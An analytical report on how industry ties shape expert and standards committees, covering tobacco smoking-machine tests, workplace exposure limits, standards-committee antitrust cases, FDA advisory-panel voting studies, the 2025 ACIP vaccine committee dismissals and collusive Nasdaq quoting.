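Governments have found it much harder to agree on such rules for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, which they founded in June 2025. The panel's conflict-of-interest policy has attracted so much attention partly because producers privately hold much of the safety data on chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025) explains that governments will nominate the members of the panel's main expert committee and elect them at a plenary meeting.

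Dozens of scientists argued in 2023 that experts with conflicts of interest should contribute only as observers. Chemistry World's *Vested interests pose threat to chemical waste and plastic pollution initiatives* reports their warning and a reply from Camilla Alexander-White of the Royal Society of Chemistry, who said the new panel would need expertise, data and goodwill from scientists in every sector, acting independently. The experience of the ozone committees best supports her view when the question is how to replace a chemical that governments have already decided to restrict. But the new panel will also assess how harmful chemicals are, and a company whose product has no replacement would then have the same reason to resist as the methyl bromide makers did.

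IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, lists the disputed wording in the draft policy in its *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026). One version would cover interests from the past four years, whereas the ozone guidelines cover only current ones. Another would require experts to disclose interests "only if significant and relevant". IPEN opposes this wording because it would let experts judge their own conflicts. It also wants the panel to publish the results of its investigations and drop most of a proposed procedure for protecting commercially sensitive information.

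The governments settled none of this at their first plenary meeting, in Geneva in February 2026. They could not agree on rules of procedure or adopt an agenda, and they adjourned without setting a date to resume, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026).

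## What did manufacturers do with seats on private standards committees?

Governments have much less say over who sits on private standards committees than over who joins a UN panel. Engineering societies and national standards bodies choose the committee members, and companies supply much of the labour. A private standard is voluntary when published, but it gains public force when legislators, regulators, insurers and courts rely on it.

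### How a private standard becomes a public rule

Private standards gain force most simply when governments adopt them into law. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), 46 American states and all but one Canadian province had adopted the society's boiler code. Many state and local governments also adopt the National Electrical Code with little or no change. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), the Court's majority described private pressures that add to the electrical code's legal force. Testing laboratories normally won't list a product that falls outside the code, many insurers won't cover a building that doesn't conform to it, and many contractors and inspectors won't use the product. A manufacturer whose product falls outside the code can therefore lose sales even in a town that has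 never adopted it.

Regulators borrow private standards too. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted nearly all of a private hygienists' association's 1968 list of exposure limits. In 1989 it adopted the association's newer list. OSHA left out 42 substances for which the government's own research institute had recommended limits, solely because the association had none. A federal appeals court struck down the 1989 limits three years later.

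According to Castleman and Ziem's *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), manufacturers facing injury claims often argue in court that they considered their product safe because they expected exposure to stay below the private limit. Judges may not know who wrote that limit. When the Supreme Court considered benzene in 1980, Justice Stevens attributed an earlier limit of 10 parts per million to the American National Standards Institute. The Regulatory Review's *Private Standards and the Benzene Case* (2022) points out that the institute oversees other standards writers and that a different body, which the opinion never mentioned, had developed this limit. The mistake didn't affect the ruling.

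### The tobacco committee's smoking machine

The international standards body ISO created its tobacco committee, TC 126, in 1968. Much of the committee's work came from CORESTA, a research organisation founded by tobacco-industry chemists in 1955 and dominated by cigarette companies and state monopolies. CORESTA ran the experiments and wrote a recommended method, which the ISO committee considered as a draft standard. Most of the people on the ISO committee also came from the industry. Apart from two people from the secretariat, only seven of the 52 people at its 1995 meeting said they represented a national standards body. The committee's chairman in that period had worked for Imperial Tobacco.

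In a 1993 letter, later released through American tobacco litigation, a Philip Morris research employee wrote that the industry controlled CORESTA completely and made up about 80 per cent of the ISO committee. The employee concluded that the best approach was to "do all the technical work within CORESTA and then have it endorsed by ISO". In 1997 the committee approved CORESTA's text for a method of measuring nicotine in indoor air with only editorial changes, an unusually clear example of the influence gained by writing the first draft.

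The committee's most important standard specifies how a machine smokes a cigarette to measure tar and nicotine. The machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. People don't smoke this way, and those who switch to a weaker cigarette tend to compensate by puffing harder or more often. Small holes in the filter also lower the reading by letting in air that dilutes the smoke, but a smoker's lips or fingers can cover them. A brand could therefore give its smokers much more tar and nicotine than the machine measured.

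ISO published a more intense test in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*, a laboratory study that used both tests, gives the newer settings as one 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, with the holes fully blocked. The machine draws about three times as much smoke per minute as under the old standard.

The low readings mattered because companies sold cigarettes as "light" or "mild", and governments treated the figures as health information. In 2001 the European Union set new limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, measured by ISO methods, although health groups had warned the methods were inadequate.

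Defenders of the test say its purpose was to compare brands under identical conditions. When the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a very similar test in 1967, it said the test did not measure what any human smoker inhaled. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, accuses the committee's critics of relying on a few highly selective quotations from company memos. No single setting can represent every smoker. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke*, which describes a proposal by a World Health Organization (WHO) study group, reports that even the amount of a toxicant per milligram of nicotine changes with the machine's settings.

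These points are a reasonable defence of machine testing, but they don't explain why ISO took until 2018 to publish a test closer to intense smoking. The delay may be partly because health agencies had largely neglected the committee. CORESTA did not always control the outcome. In 1996 its scientists noted that government laboratories wanted a say and had ISO's support, so they decided to wait for ISO's amendments before publishing their own revised methods. For hand-rolled cigarettes, however, they proposed to invite outside laboratories only after CORESTA had settled the method.

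ISO now lists the WHO and an alliance of tobacco-control groups as partners of TC 126, alongside CORESTA and two tobacco trade associations. These partners may contribute but cannot vote. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry, does not bind ISO. The committee has set up groups on vapes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches. ISO's public page on the committee does not show who employs the delegates, so it is unclear what share of delegates still comes from the industry.

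### Exposure limits for American workers

OSHA adopted limits set by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which despite its name is a private body with no formal ties to the US government. Its committee has published limits on chemicals in workplace air, called threshold limit values, since 1946. The members were originally public officials, and from the start they weighed workers' health against the cost to industry.

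The committee depended on companies for data. State agencies had few staff and no adequate laboratories, academics relied on industry for research money, and no law required companies to share what they knew about their workers' health. In 1969 the committee's chairman, the government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". The following year the committee brought in two Dow Chemical employees as liaison members, and a DuPont hygienist joined them in 1972.

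Castleman and Ziem found from the committee's minutes that these members had primary responsibility for documenting limits on their own employers' products. Dow's Theodore Torkelson handled vinyl chloride and the company's pesticide Dursban, while DuPont's James Morgan handled its pesticide Lannate. The two were also half of a four-member subcommittee on carcinogens. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained in his resignation letter that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. He cited a limit of 100 ppm for ethylene glycol, a concentration that volunteers at rest had found intolerable within minutes or even seconds.

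Castleman and Ziem also read the ACGIH's published justification for every chemical limit in its 1986 edition. They judged that unpublished company communications had been important for 89 substances, and for another 15 these communications were the only source cited. Together, the 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list. They acknowledge that other experts would have chosen a slightly different set, since importance was a matter of judgement.

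They could find written copies of far less than half of this material. Some of it was probably never written down, since Stokinger recalled that companies gave some information by telephone. The justification for the limit on zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber-making, referred to many years of use without harm. When New Jersey's health department asked B.F. Goodrich for the evidence, the company replied that it had thrown the letter away and that nobody had done an organised study of exposed workers.

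A committee could also set a lax limit without having a company employee as a member. In 1948, the year British researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer in a factory that made arsenic sheep dip, the ACGIH raised its arsenic limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It gave no reason at the time. In 1962 it defended the higher limit by citing a smelting company's experience, which the company's medical director had reported in confidence. Stokinger had told the director it was surprising to see "what a clean bill of health" the report gave. OSHA enforced the 500-microgram limit until 1978, when it cut it to 10.

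Roach and Rappaport (1990) tested the ACGIH's exposure limits against its own evidence in *But They Are Not Thresholds*. The ACGIH defined a limit as a concentration to which "nearly all workers" could be exposed day after day without adverse effect. Roach and Rappaport collected the published human studies the ACGIH had cited and kept those that reported both the exposure and the number of people affected.

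| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people studied | 158 | 72 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in limits that reported exposures account for | 26% | 61% |

The 1976 groups include people exposed above the limits, while the 1986 groups were all exposed at or below them. The share of people affected ranged from none to all of a group. The 1976 limit for butyl alcohol, a solvent, was 50 ppm, a concentration at which all ten volunteers in a cited study had pronounced throat irritation. Roach and Rappaport concluded from the last row of the table that many limits reflected what factories had already achieved. Limits tended to be high for chemicals whose studies reported high exposures.

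The overall percentages are less informative than they look because they count throat irritation and blood damage equally, and most groups were small. Also, more than 40 per cent of the people in the 1976 calculation belonged to one group of 1,182 exposed to the explosive tetryl. Without that group, the affected share rises from 17 to 27 per cent. The figures are hard to reconcile with "nearly all", but they do not estimate how many workers the limits harmed.

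The hygienists replied that the critics had misunderstood the limits. Ernest Mastromatteo, then the committee's chair, said the limits were based on health and on a belief in thresholds below which no harm would occur, although they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers. Stokinger went further and said that in more than 40 years nobody had suffered serious health effects while exposures stayed at or below the limits. Galer and colleagues (1992) called the limits a valuable tool and included them among the measures credited with substantially reducing occupational illness.

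That last defence could be correct even if many of the limits were too high, because a lax limit may still make a workplace safer than no limit would. Stokinger's claim is much harder to accept. Castleman and Ziem report that by 1964, asbestosis or occupational cancer accounted for nearly half of deaths among asbestos insulation workers, whose average exposure had been of the same order as the limit. Some of those workers may have breathed more than the limit allowed, but the record gave little reason for confidence that the limit was safe.

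The company members' contribution is hard to judge. They joined in 1970, after the committee had set many of its limits, and officials who were willing to consider cost might have chosen achievable levels anyway. The committee's dependence on company data probably did more damage than the seats, though letting members document their own employers' chemicals made the problem worse.

The ACGIH responded partly by rewriting the justifications for its limits. Castleman (1994) reports in *ACGIH* that the next edition removed citations to unpublished company communications that had been critical for more than 100 limits. This made the companies' influence harder to trace but didn't show that the limits now had better support. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* still defines the limits as protecting "nearly all workers" and now specifies exposure over a working lifetime.

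### The boiler committee's letter

In the boiler affair, McDonnell & Miller used its position on a committee to make a rule seem stricter. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped the company's vice president, John James, with the letter of enquiry. Hardin was an executive at Hartford, an insurer controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin worded the letter so that the answer was likely to be unfavourable to Hydrolevel.

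The engineers' society routinely forwarded such enquiries to Hardin, and it sent him this one, which he had helped write. He answered without consulting the subcommittee, which he could do if he treated his reply as unofficial. A member of the society's staff signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off a boiler's fuel, because bubbling water could dip below its sensor while the overall level was safe. Hardin wrote that a device with a delay could not ensure that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that the device could still cut off the fuel in time if its sensor sat high enough.

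When Hydrolevel complained, the full committee wrote in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Buyers continued to resist Hydrolevel's product. The society investigated after a newspaper report in 1974 and cleared its officials without discovering James's part in the original letter. He revealed it at a Senate hearing the following year. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

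The society argued that it should not have to pay for wrongs its volunteers had committed for their employers' benefit. Three dissenting justices thought it should be liable only if it had authorised or approved the conduct. They noted that it received 20,000 to 30,000 enquiries a year about the boiler code alone. The majority answered that the society had lent the officers its reputation and was the only body able to supervise them systematically. The society eventually settled for $4.75 million, after McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000.

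The evidence also included a 1973 recommendation by a McDonnell & Miller executive that the company keep James on. The executive praised his skill at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the firm's products, and called this a "planned strategy" that had helped it win more than 70 per cent of the market. A long campaign would come closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than the letter alone does, but an executive who wanted to keep James had reason to exaggerate his achievements.

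### The vote against plastic conduit

Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building, could keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code without controlling a committee. In 1980 almost all conduit was steel. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, had more than 31,500 members from industry, government, fire services and other fields. After one of its expert panels approved a proposal to permit plastic conduit, the proposal needed only a simple majority of the members present at the association's annual meeting.

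Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests to plan a response. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

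The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules, although they had circumvented them. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Allied's lawyer relied on the association's statement that interested members could choose their representatives and instruct them how to vote. Allied also argued that it was seeking to influence the law, since so many governments would adopt the code, and that antitrust law protects attempts to persuade governments.

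By seven votes to two, the Court refused that protection to a company that had an economic interest in the decision and had helped make it. Allied could argue against plastic before the association or lobby governments directly, but it was liable for the harm it caused its rival by packing the meeting. The jury had awarded $3.8 million, which the law tripled, for sales the plastic-conduit maker lost because the code excluded its product. The award did not cover losses caused by governments adopting the code.

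Allied's concern that plastic conduit could burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had a scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the conduit was unsafe. The association approved the material for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. That sequence fits a real concern about tall buildings, but it also suggests that a complete ban in the 1981 code was stricter than necessary.

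### Lax standards and standards that exclude rivals

In the tobacco and workplace cases, a lax test or limit helped manufacturers as a group, and smokers or workers bore the risk. In the boiler and conduit cases, an established manufacturer used a strict rule against a competitor. A company's influence can therefore make a standard too weak or too strict, so strict rules are not good evidence that a committee is independent. The same company could seek a lax limit for its own product and a strict one for a substitute.

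The two kinds of influence also differ in who is likely to discover them. An excluded rival quickly notices lost sales and can sue. The plastic-conduit maker went to court 17 months after the vote. Hydrolevel took about four years, mostly because it did not know who had planned the letter. When a standard is too lax, no manufacturer has a commercial reason to complain, and an injured worker may not know that a private committee set the limit. The ACGIH's arsenic limit remained at 500 micrograms for almost 30 years.

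Antitrust law gave Hydrolevel and the plastic-conduit maker a remedy, but it is poorly suited to lax standards because it protects competition. A cigarette test that makes every brand look better than it is may not harm any competitor. Giving a rival manufacturer a seat may not prevent lax standards either, because two cigarette companies can both benefit from a misleading test. Rules that balance a committee's membership therefore need to count smokers, workers or others who bear the risk as a separate interest, even when the manufacturers compete fiercely.

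## Do members' financial ties change how expert committees vote?

The evidence about private standards committees comes mostly from letters, minutes and lawsuits, and much of it survives because something went wrong. The record is fuller for American medicines committees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a panel of outside experts to vote on the evidence before deciding whether a medicine may be sold. The meeting transcripts show how members voted and which of them had disclosed financial ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare the votes of experts with and without ties who heard the same evidence.

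Most voting members are academics and practising doctors. Company representatives may sit on the panels but do not vote, and in 2025 the FDA moved to restrict their membership. The studies therefore measure how experts with financial ties to companies vote.

### How researchers match votes to ties

Before each meeting, committee members fill in a confidential form about their investments, jobs, patents, grants, consulting work and speaking fees. FDA officials decide who may take part, sometimes by granting a waiver from the conflict rules. The committee's secretary then reads out a statement of members' ties at the start of the meeting. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, matched the ties in these statements to the votes later in the transcript. The person who recorded the votes could not see the ties, so the ties could not influence how that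 person classified unclear answers.

A committee may vote on several questions in a day, some of them minor. Lurie and colleagues chose one yes-or-no question per meeting. They gave priority to votes on approving or withdrawing a drug and picked at random if several qualified. To compare individual members, they had to exclude unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a financial tie, because neither can show a difference between members with and without such ties.

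If six of ten members without financial ties vote for a drug, and ties make no difference, each member with ties at that meeting should have about a 60 per cent chance of voting for it. Lurie and colleagues simulated the votes of members with ties on this basis 100,000 times and checked whether the real total fell outside the usual range. Comparing members within a meeting controls for the drug's quality, since a very good drug gets votes from everyone, but not for differences between members, such as expertise or general opinion of the industry.

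### The first vote studies

Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. If each person is counted once for every meeting they attended, 28 per cent disclosed a conflict. The recusal rate was about 1 per cent. Only 76 meetings had a suitable vote on a particular product, and removing everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the result at any of them.

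Individual members with any tie were still slightly more likely than untied members to vote for the drug, by a factor of 1.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Lurie and colleagues describe this as each conflicted member making the meeting 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug, but they compared individual votes, so the effect on a meeting's result would usually be smaller.

The difference came from members with ties to a competitor, who were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, although the competitor would presumably have preferred it to fail. For members with ties to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, the ratio was 0.74. That figure rested on 11 meetings and had an interval of 0.39 to 1.39, so it is weak evidence either way. Lurie and colleagues suggested that FDA screening might have admitted people with sponsor ties only if those ties were minor, or that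 a tie to any drug company might indicate a favourable attitude to the industry.

The FDA interpreted the same results as evidence that members tend to vote against their financial interests, and it paid for a larger study. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, analysed 172 votes up to early 2008 and included panels on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. They found no evidence that members favoured companies they had ties to. Removing tied members would have changed seven of 139 outcomes, in no consistent direction. For example, one panel voted 9–6 that the benefits of the nasal flu vaccine FluMist exceeded its risks for certain young children, but would have decided against it without the tied members.

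Ackerley and colleagues also showed that one of the earlier results was misleading. Lurie and colleagues had found that removing members with conflicts made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only eight. But removing anyone from a unanimous vote in favour shrinks the margin, whether or not that person is biased. In the larger study, with unanimous votes excluded, removing members with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

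A third analysis, the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), covered 5,719 votes. It found that experts with financial ties voted for approval 64.2 per cent of the time and other experts 62.6 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The institute's board included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, and the FDA had reason to welcome a finding that its panels were sound. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but researchers in this field may also have conflicts of interest.

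A vote in 2005 suggests that ties may occasionally decide the outcome. A panel was considering the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting was not part of their main study because it took place after the study period. The study would also have excluded it because the FDA had classified it as a general meeting.

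### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used a much larger set of votes and separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. About 13 per cent of participants at a typical meeting had a reported conflict. The most common kinds were consulting (34 per cent of conflicts) and ownership interests (25 per cent), according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

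The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) converted her main results into probabilities. Members overall had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63 per cent for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84 per cent for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone.

Pham-Kanter reports odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of members without ties. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from her published p-values.

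| Member's tie | Odds ratio | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 15 |

The contrast between the first two rows fits better with loyalty to a particular company, or dependence on it, than with expertise or a general liking for the drug industry. If ties merely identified people with more expertise or a liking for the industry, members with ties to several companies should have favoured sponsors at least as much as those with ties to one. Pham-Kanter found no significant bias among members with several ties. Someone who consults for both a sponsor and its rival may also have less to gain from either result. Members who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely than untied members to vote for the sponsor.

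This could also explain why the earlier studies found so little. They grouped together everyone with a sponsor tie, including people who also worked for competitors. A rule that simply counts ties would have the same flaw and could remove experts who show no sign of bias.

The interval for members with several ties includes 1.49, the estimate for members with only a sponsor tie, so the two groups may have been equally biased. The advisory board result is clearly above 1, but its size is very uncertain.

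The link between financial ties and votes also depends on how a conflict is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) reports a weak positive link between conflicts and voting for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but a significant negative link under a broader one. It reports stronger evidence that members' expertise and other characteristics influence their votes.

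### When an 11-point shift changes the result

A shift from 52 to 63 per cent sounds large, but one member's bias only matters when the rest of the panel is evenly divided. Take a panel of 13, which is close to the average size. Suppose that 12 untied members each have a 52 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of one another, and that the thirteenth has ties only to the sponsor and a 63 per cent chance. The thirteenth vote is decisive if the others split 6–6. The probability of that is:

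924 × 0.52⁶ × 0.48⁶ ≈ 0.22

(There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 vote yes.) The tie therefore raises the chance of a majority for the drug by 0.11 × 0.22, or about 2.5 percentage points, which changes the result on roughly one panel in 40.

| Members of the 13 with ties only to the sponsor | Chance of a majority for the drug |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 13 | 83% |

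One committee member who also sits on the sponsor's advisory board, with an 84 per cent chance of voting yes, would raise the chance of a majority yes vote by about 7 percentage points.

In practice, members' votes aren't independent, because they all look at the same trials. Nearly half of the votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed were unanimous, and no single member's bias could have changed those outcomes. But when a drug divides the panel evenly, one member with a financial tie has an 11 per cent chance of changing the outcome. Averaging over all meetings hides this effect in close cases, which are presumably where the FDA most needs advice.

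The early studies removed tied members' votes from the count and found that this would rarely have reversed a result. That is reassuring about the vote count, but it can't show how the panels would have voted if experts without ties had replaced those members. Removing a tied member's vote discards even a yes that an unbiased expert would also have cast, and it leaves in place any votes the member changed by persuading colleagues during the discussion.

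### The vaccine committee and the dismissals of June 2025

On 9 June 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) (KFF, 2025). The government gave conflicts of interest as a reason. ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive a vaccine and when, and insurers and some states use its recommendations to decide what to cover.

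Kennedy said he was restoring public trust. He cited "persistent conflicts of interest" and called the panel "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*. He also alleged that 97 per cent of members had omissions on their conflict-of-interest forms. Think Global Health (2025) traces this figure to a 2009 audit of forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies had submitted in 2007. The forms were 18 years old, many came from other committees, and an omission is not the same as a conflict.

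Two months after the dismissals, a study of members' reported conflicts from 2000 to 2024 appeared in JAMA. Its authors included Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, and Peter Lurie, both of whom had earlier reported links between ties and votes on drug panels. USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* summarises the results:

| | CDC committee (ACIP) | FDA vaccine committee |
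|---|---|---|
| Highest annual rate, in the 2000s | 43% | 27% |
| Average share of members with a conflict at a meeting since 2016 | 6.2% | 1.9% |

By 2024 the CDC committee's annual rate of conflicts of interest was 5 per cent, according to The Sun Malaysia. The average since 2016 works out at about one member per meeting on a committee of 17. Most of the conflicts were research grants. Less than 1 per cent involved personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees or shares. The CDC figures may be too high, because the government's data included some ties that it didn't consider conflicts.

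These figures contradict the claim that financial conflicts had persisted at a high level. Kennedy's complaint would have been much easier to defend in the early 2000s. The study counted members' financial ties, not their votes, so it doesn't directly address the charge that the committee was a rubber stamp. But ACIP generally considers vaccines that the FDA has already judged safe and effective, and a committee without financial ties would probably recommend most of them for at least some people.

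Kennedy's new appointees soon helped change policy. In December 2025 the CDC moved the first hepatitis B dose, which babies had received at birth for 30 years, to two months or later unless the mother tested positive, as BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* (2026) reports. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations to 11 without consulting the committee.

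On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and suspended the votes the new committee had taken. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge blocks Kennedy’s overhaul of childhood vaccine policies*, he found that the committee lacked the balanced membership the law requires, and that only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. He also criticised Kennedy for skipping the usual screening of candidates. The committee cancelled its meeting that week, and its members received conflicting accounts of whether it still existed, as Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026) report in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*.

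The government appealed. At a hearing in October, one appeals judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. By the end of that month, the committee had not met since December 2025 and the government was seeking nominations for new members, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026). tdefender is the news service of Children's Health Defense, which has tried to join the lawsuit.

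IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a man with asthma whose insurer charged him $40 for a flu vaccine because ACIP had not recommended it, although the FDA had approved it in August. If a recommendation comes in January 2027, many insurers might not have to cover such a vaccine in full until January 2029.

The large majority of the dismissed members had reported no conflict. Dismissing everyone also did nothing to ensure impartial replacements, since a person can hold a fixed view of vaccines without being paid by anyone. Even a more orderly exclusion can have unexpected effects. Cooper and Riskind found that after Congress effectively barred members with conflicts from the FDA's drug panels, average expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. If ties had been the main reason for approval votes, those votes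 should have become less common.

### What the vote studies can miss

At the time of Lurie's study, FDA rules automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Experts with the largest holdings therefore never voted, so the measured effect may be smaller than it would be on a body with no such rule.

A company is likely to invite doctors who already believe in its drug to join its advisory board, and those doctors might have voted for the drug even without being paid. Some of the gap between 84 and 52 per cent could therefore reflect opinions they held before they were paid. A regulator that wants an open-minded panel still has reason to worry about such members, but banning the payments wouldn't change their opinions.

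Undisclosed ties probably make the effect look smaller, because they put some tied members into the untied comparison group. The FDA refused to give Lurie and colleagues the confidential forms, so they had to rely on what the secretary read aloud. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation of a cardiologist on a device panel. A company had paid him $100,000 or more, and he had taken part in the panel's review of one of its products. Patient and consumer representatives may also be active in groups that drug companies fund, and Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, say the FDA has given these connections less attention.

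Payments after a vote are even harder to capture. On the FDA's form, members report past and current interests and any they are negotiating. A member who hopes for a consultancy next year but hasn't discussed it with anyone has nothing to report. If the offer comes, the vote data will still list that member as having no financial ties.

The studies also do not establish which votes were right. Experts who have worked with a drug may favour it because they understand it better, so a tied member's vote for approval could be more accurate than an untied member's vote against. The Searle institute's study, by Golec and Cooper, tried to get around this by using share prices as a forecast of each vote. Gaffney reports that committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42 per cent of the approval votes that surprised investors. But investors were predicting what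 a committee would do and could learn about its members' ties, so a biased vote they expected would not count as a surprise.

These studies offer little direct evidence about producers' own employees. Of the roughly 950 ties that Ackerley and colleagues listed, only six were jobs held by a member or a member's spouse. Most of the rest were consulting fees, investments, grants and speaking fees, which usually matter less to a person than a salary and a career. An employee resembles the members in Pham-Kanter's study who had ties only to the sponsor, so the 11-point effect found for them may well understate the effect for a company engineer on a standards committee. This would be difficult to check on an ISO committee, because countries cast the formal votes, which don't show how any individual delegate would have voted.

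## How have regulators run by their own industry performed?

Unlike a medicines panel, where individual members have financial ties, a self-regulatory organisation has a tie as a whole, because the firms it regulates pay for it and often help to govern it. American stockbrokers formed such a body, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), in 1939. It wrote rules for its members and disciplined them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). From 1971 it also ran the Nasdaq stock market, so it had to police a business that it wanted to grow.

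### The missing prices on Nasdaq

Nasdaq dealers, known as market makers, bought shares at one price and sold them at a slightly higher one. In the early 1990s they quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, including Apple. Without odd eighths, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them at the quoted prices would therefore lose at least $250. With a spread of 12.5 cents, the loss would have been $125. Trading activity didn't explain the pattern, which raised the possibility of tacit collusion.

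National newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and the average spread fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Publicity may not fully explain the change, because at a meeting three days earlier an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads.

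The SEC then investigated, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped calls. Traders described a convention that dealers used only even eighths when their own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart. Dealers who broke it received harassing phone calls, and some others refused to trade with them. Yet the same firms used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the general public couldn't see.

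A later paper, *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offers a more innocent explanation. Brokers often sent their orders to a preferred dealer even when another dealer was quoting the best price, so a dealer had little to gain by improving its quote. The Justice Department also found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. But the practice of sending orders to preferred dealers doesn't explain the phone calls, and an explanation based on stable features of the market doesn't easily explain why spreads halved in a day.

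### Why the dealers' association did nothing

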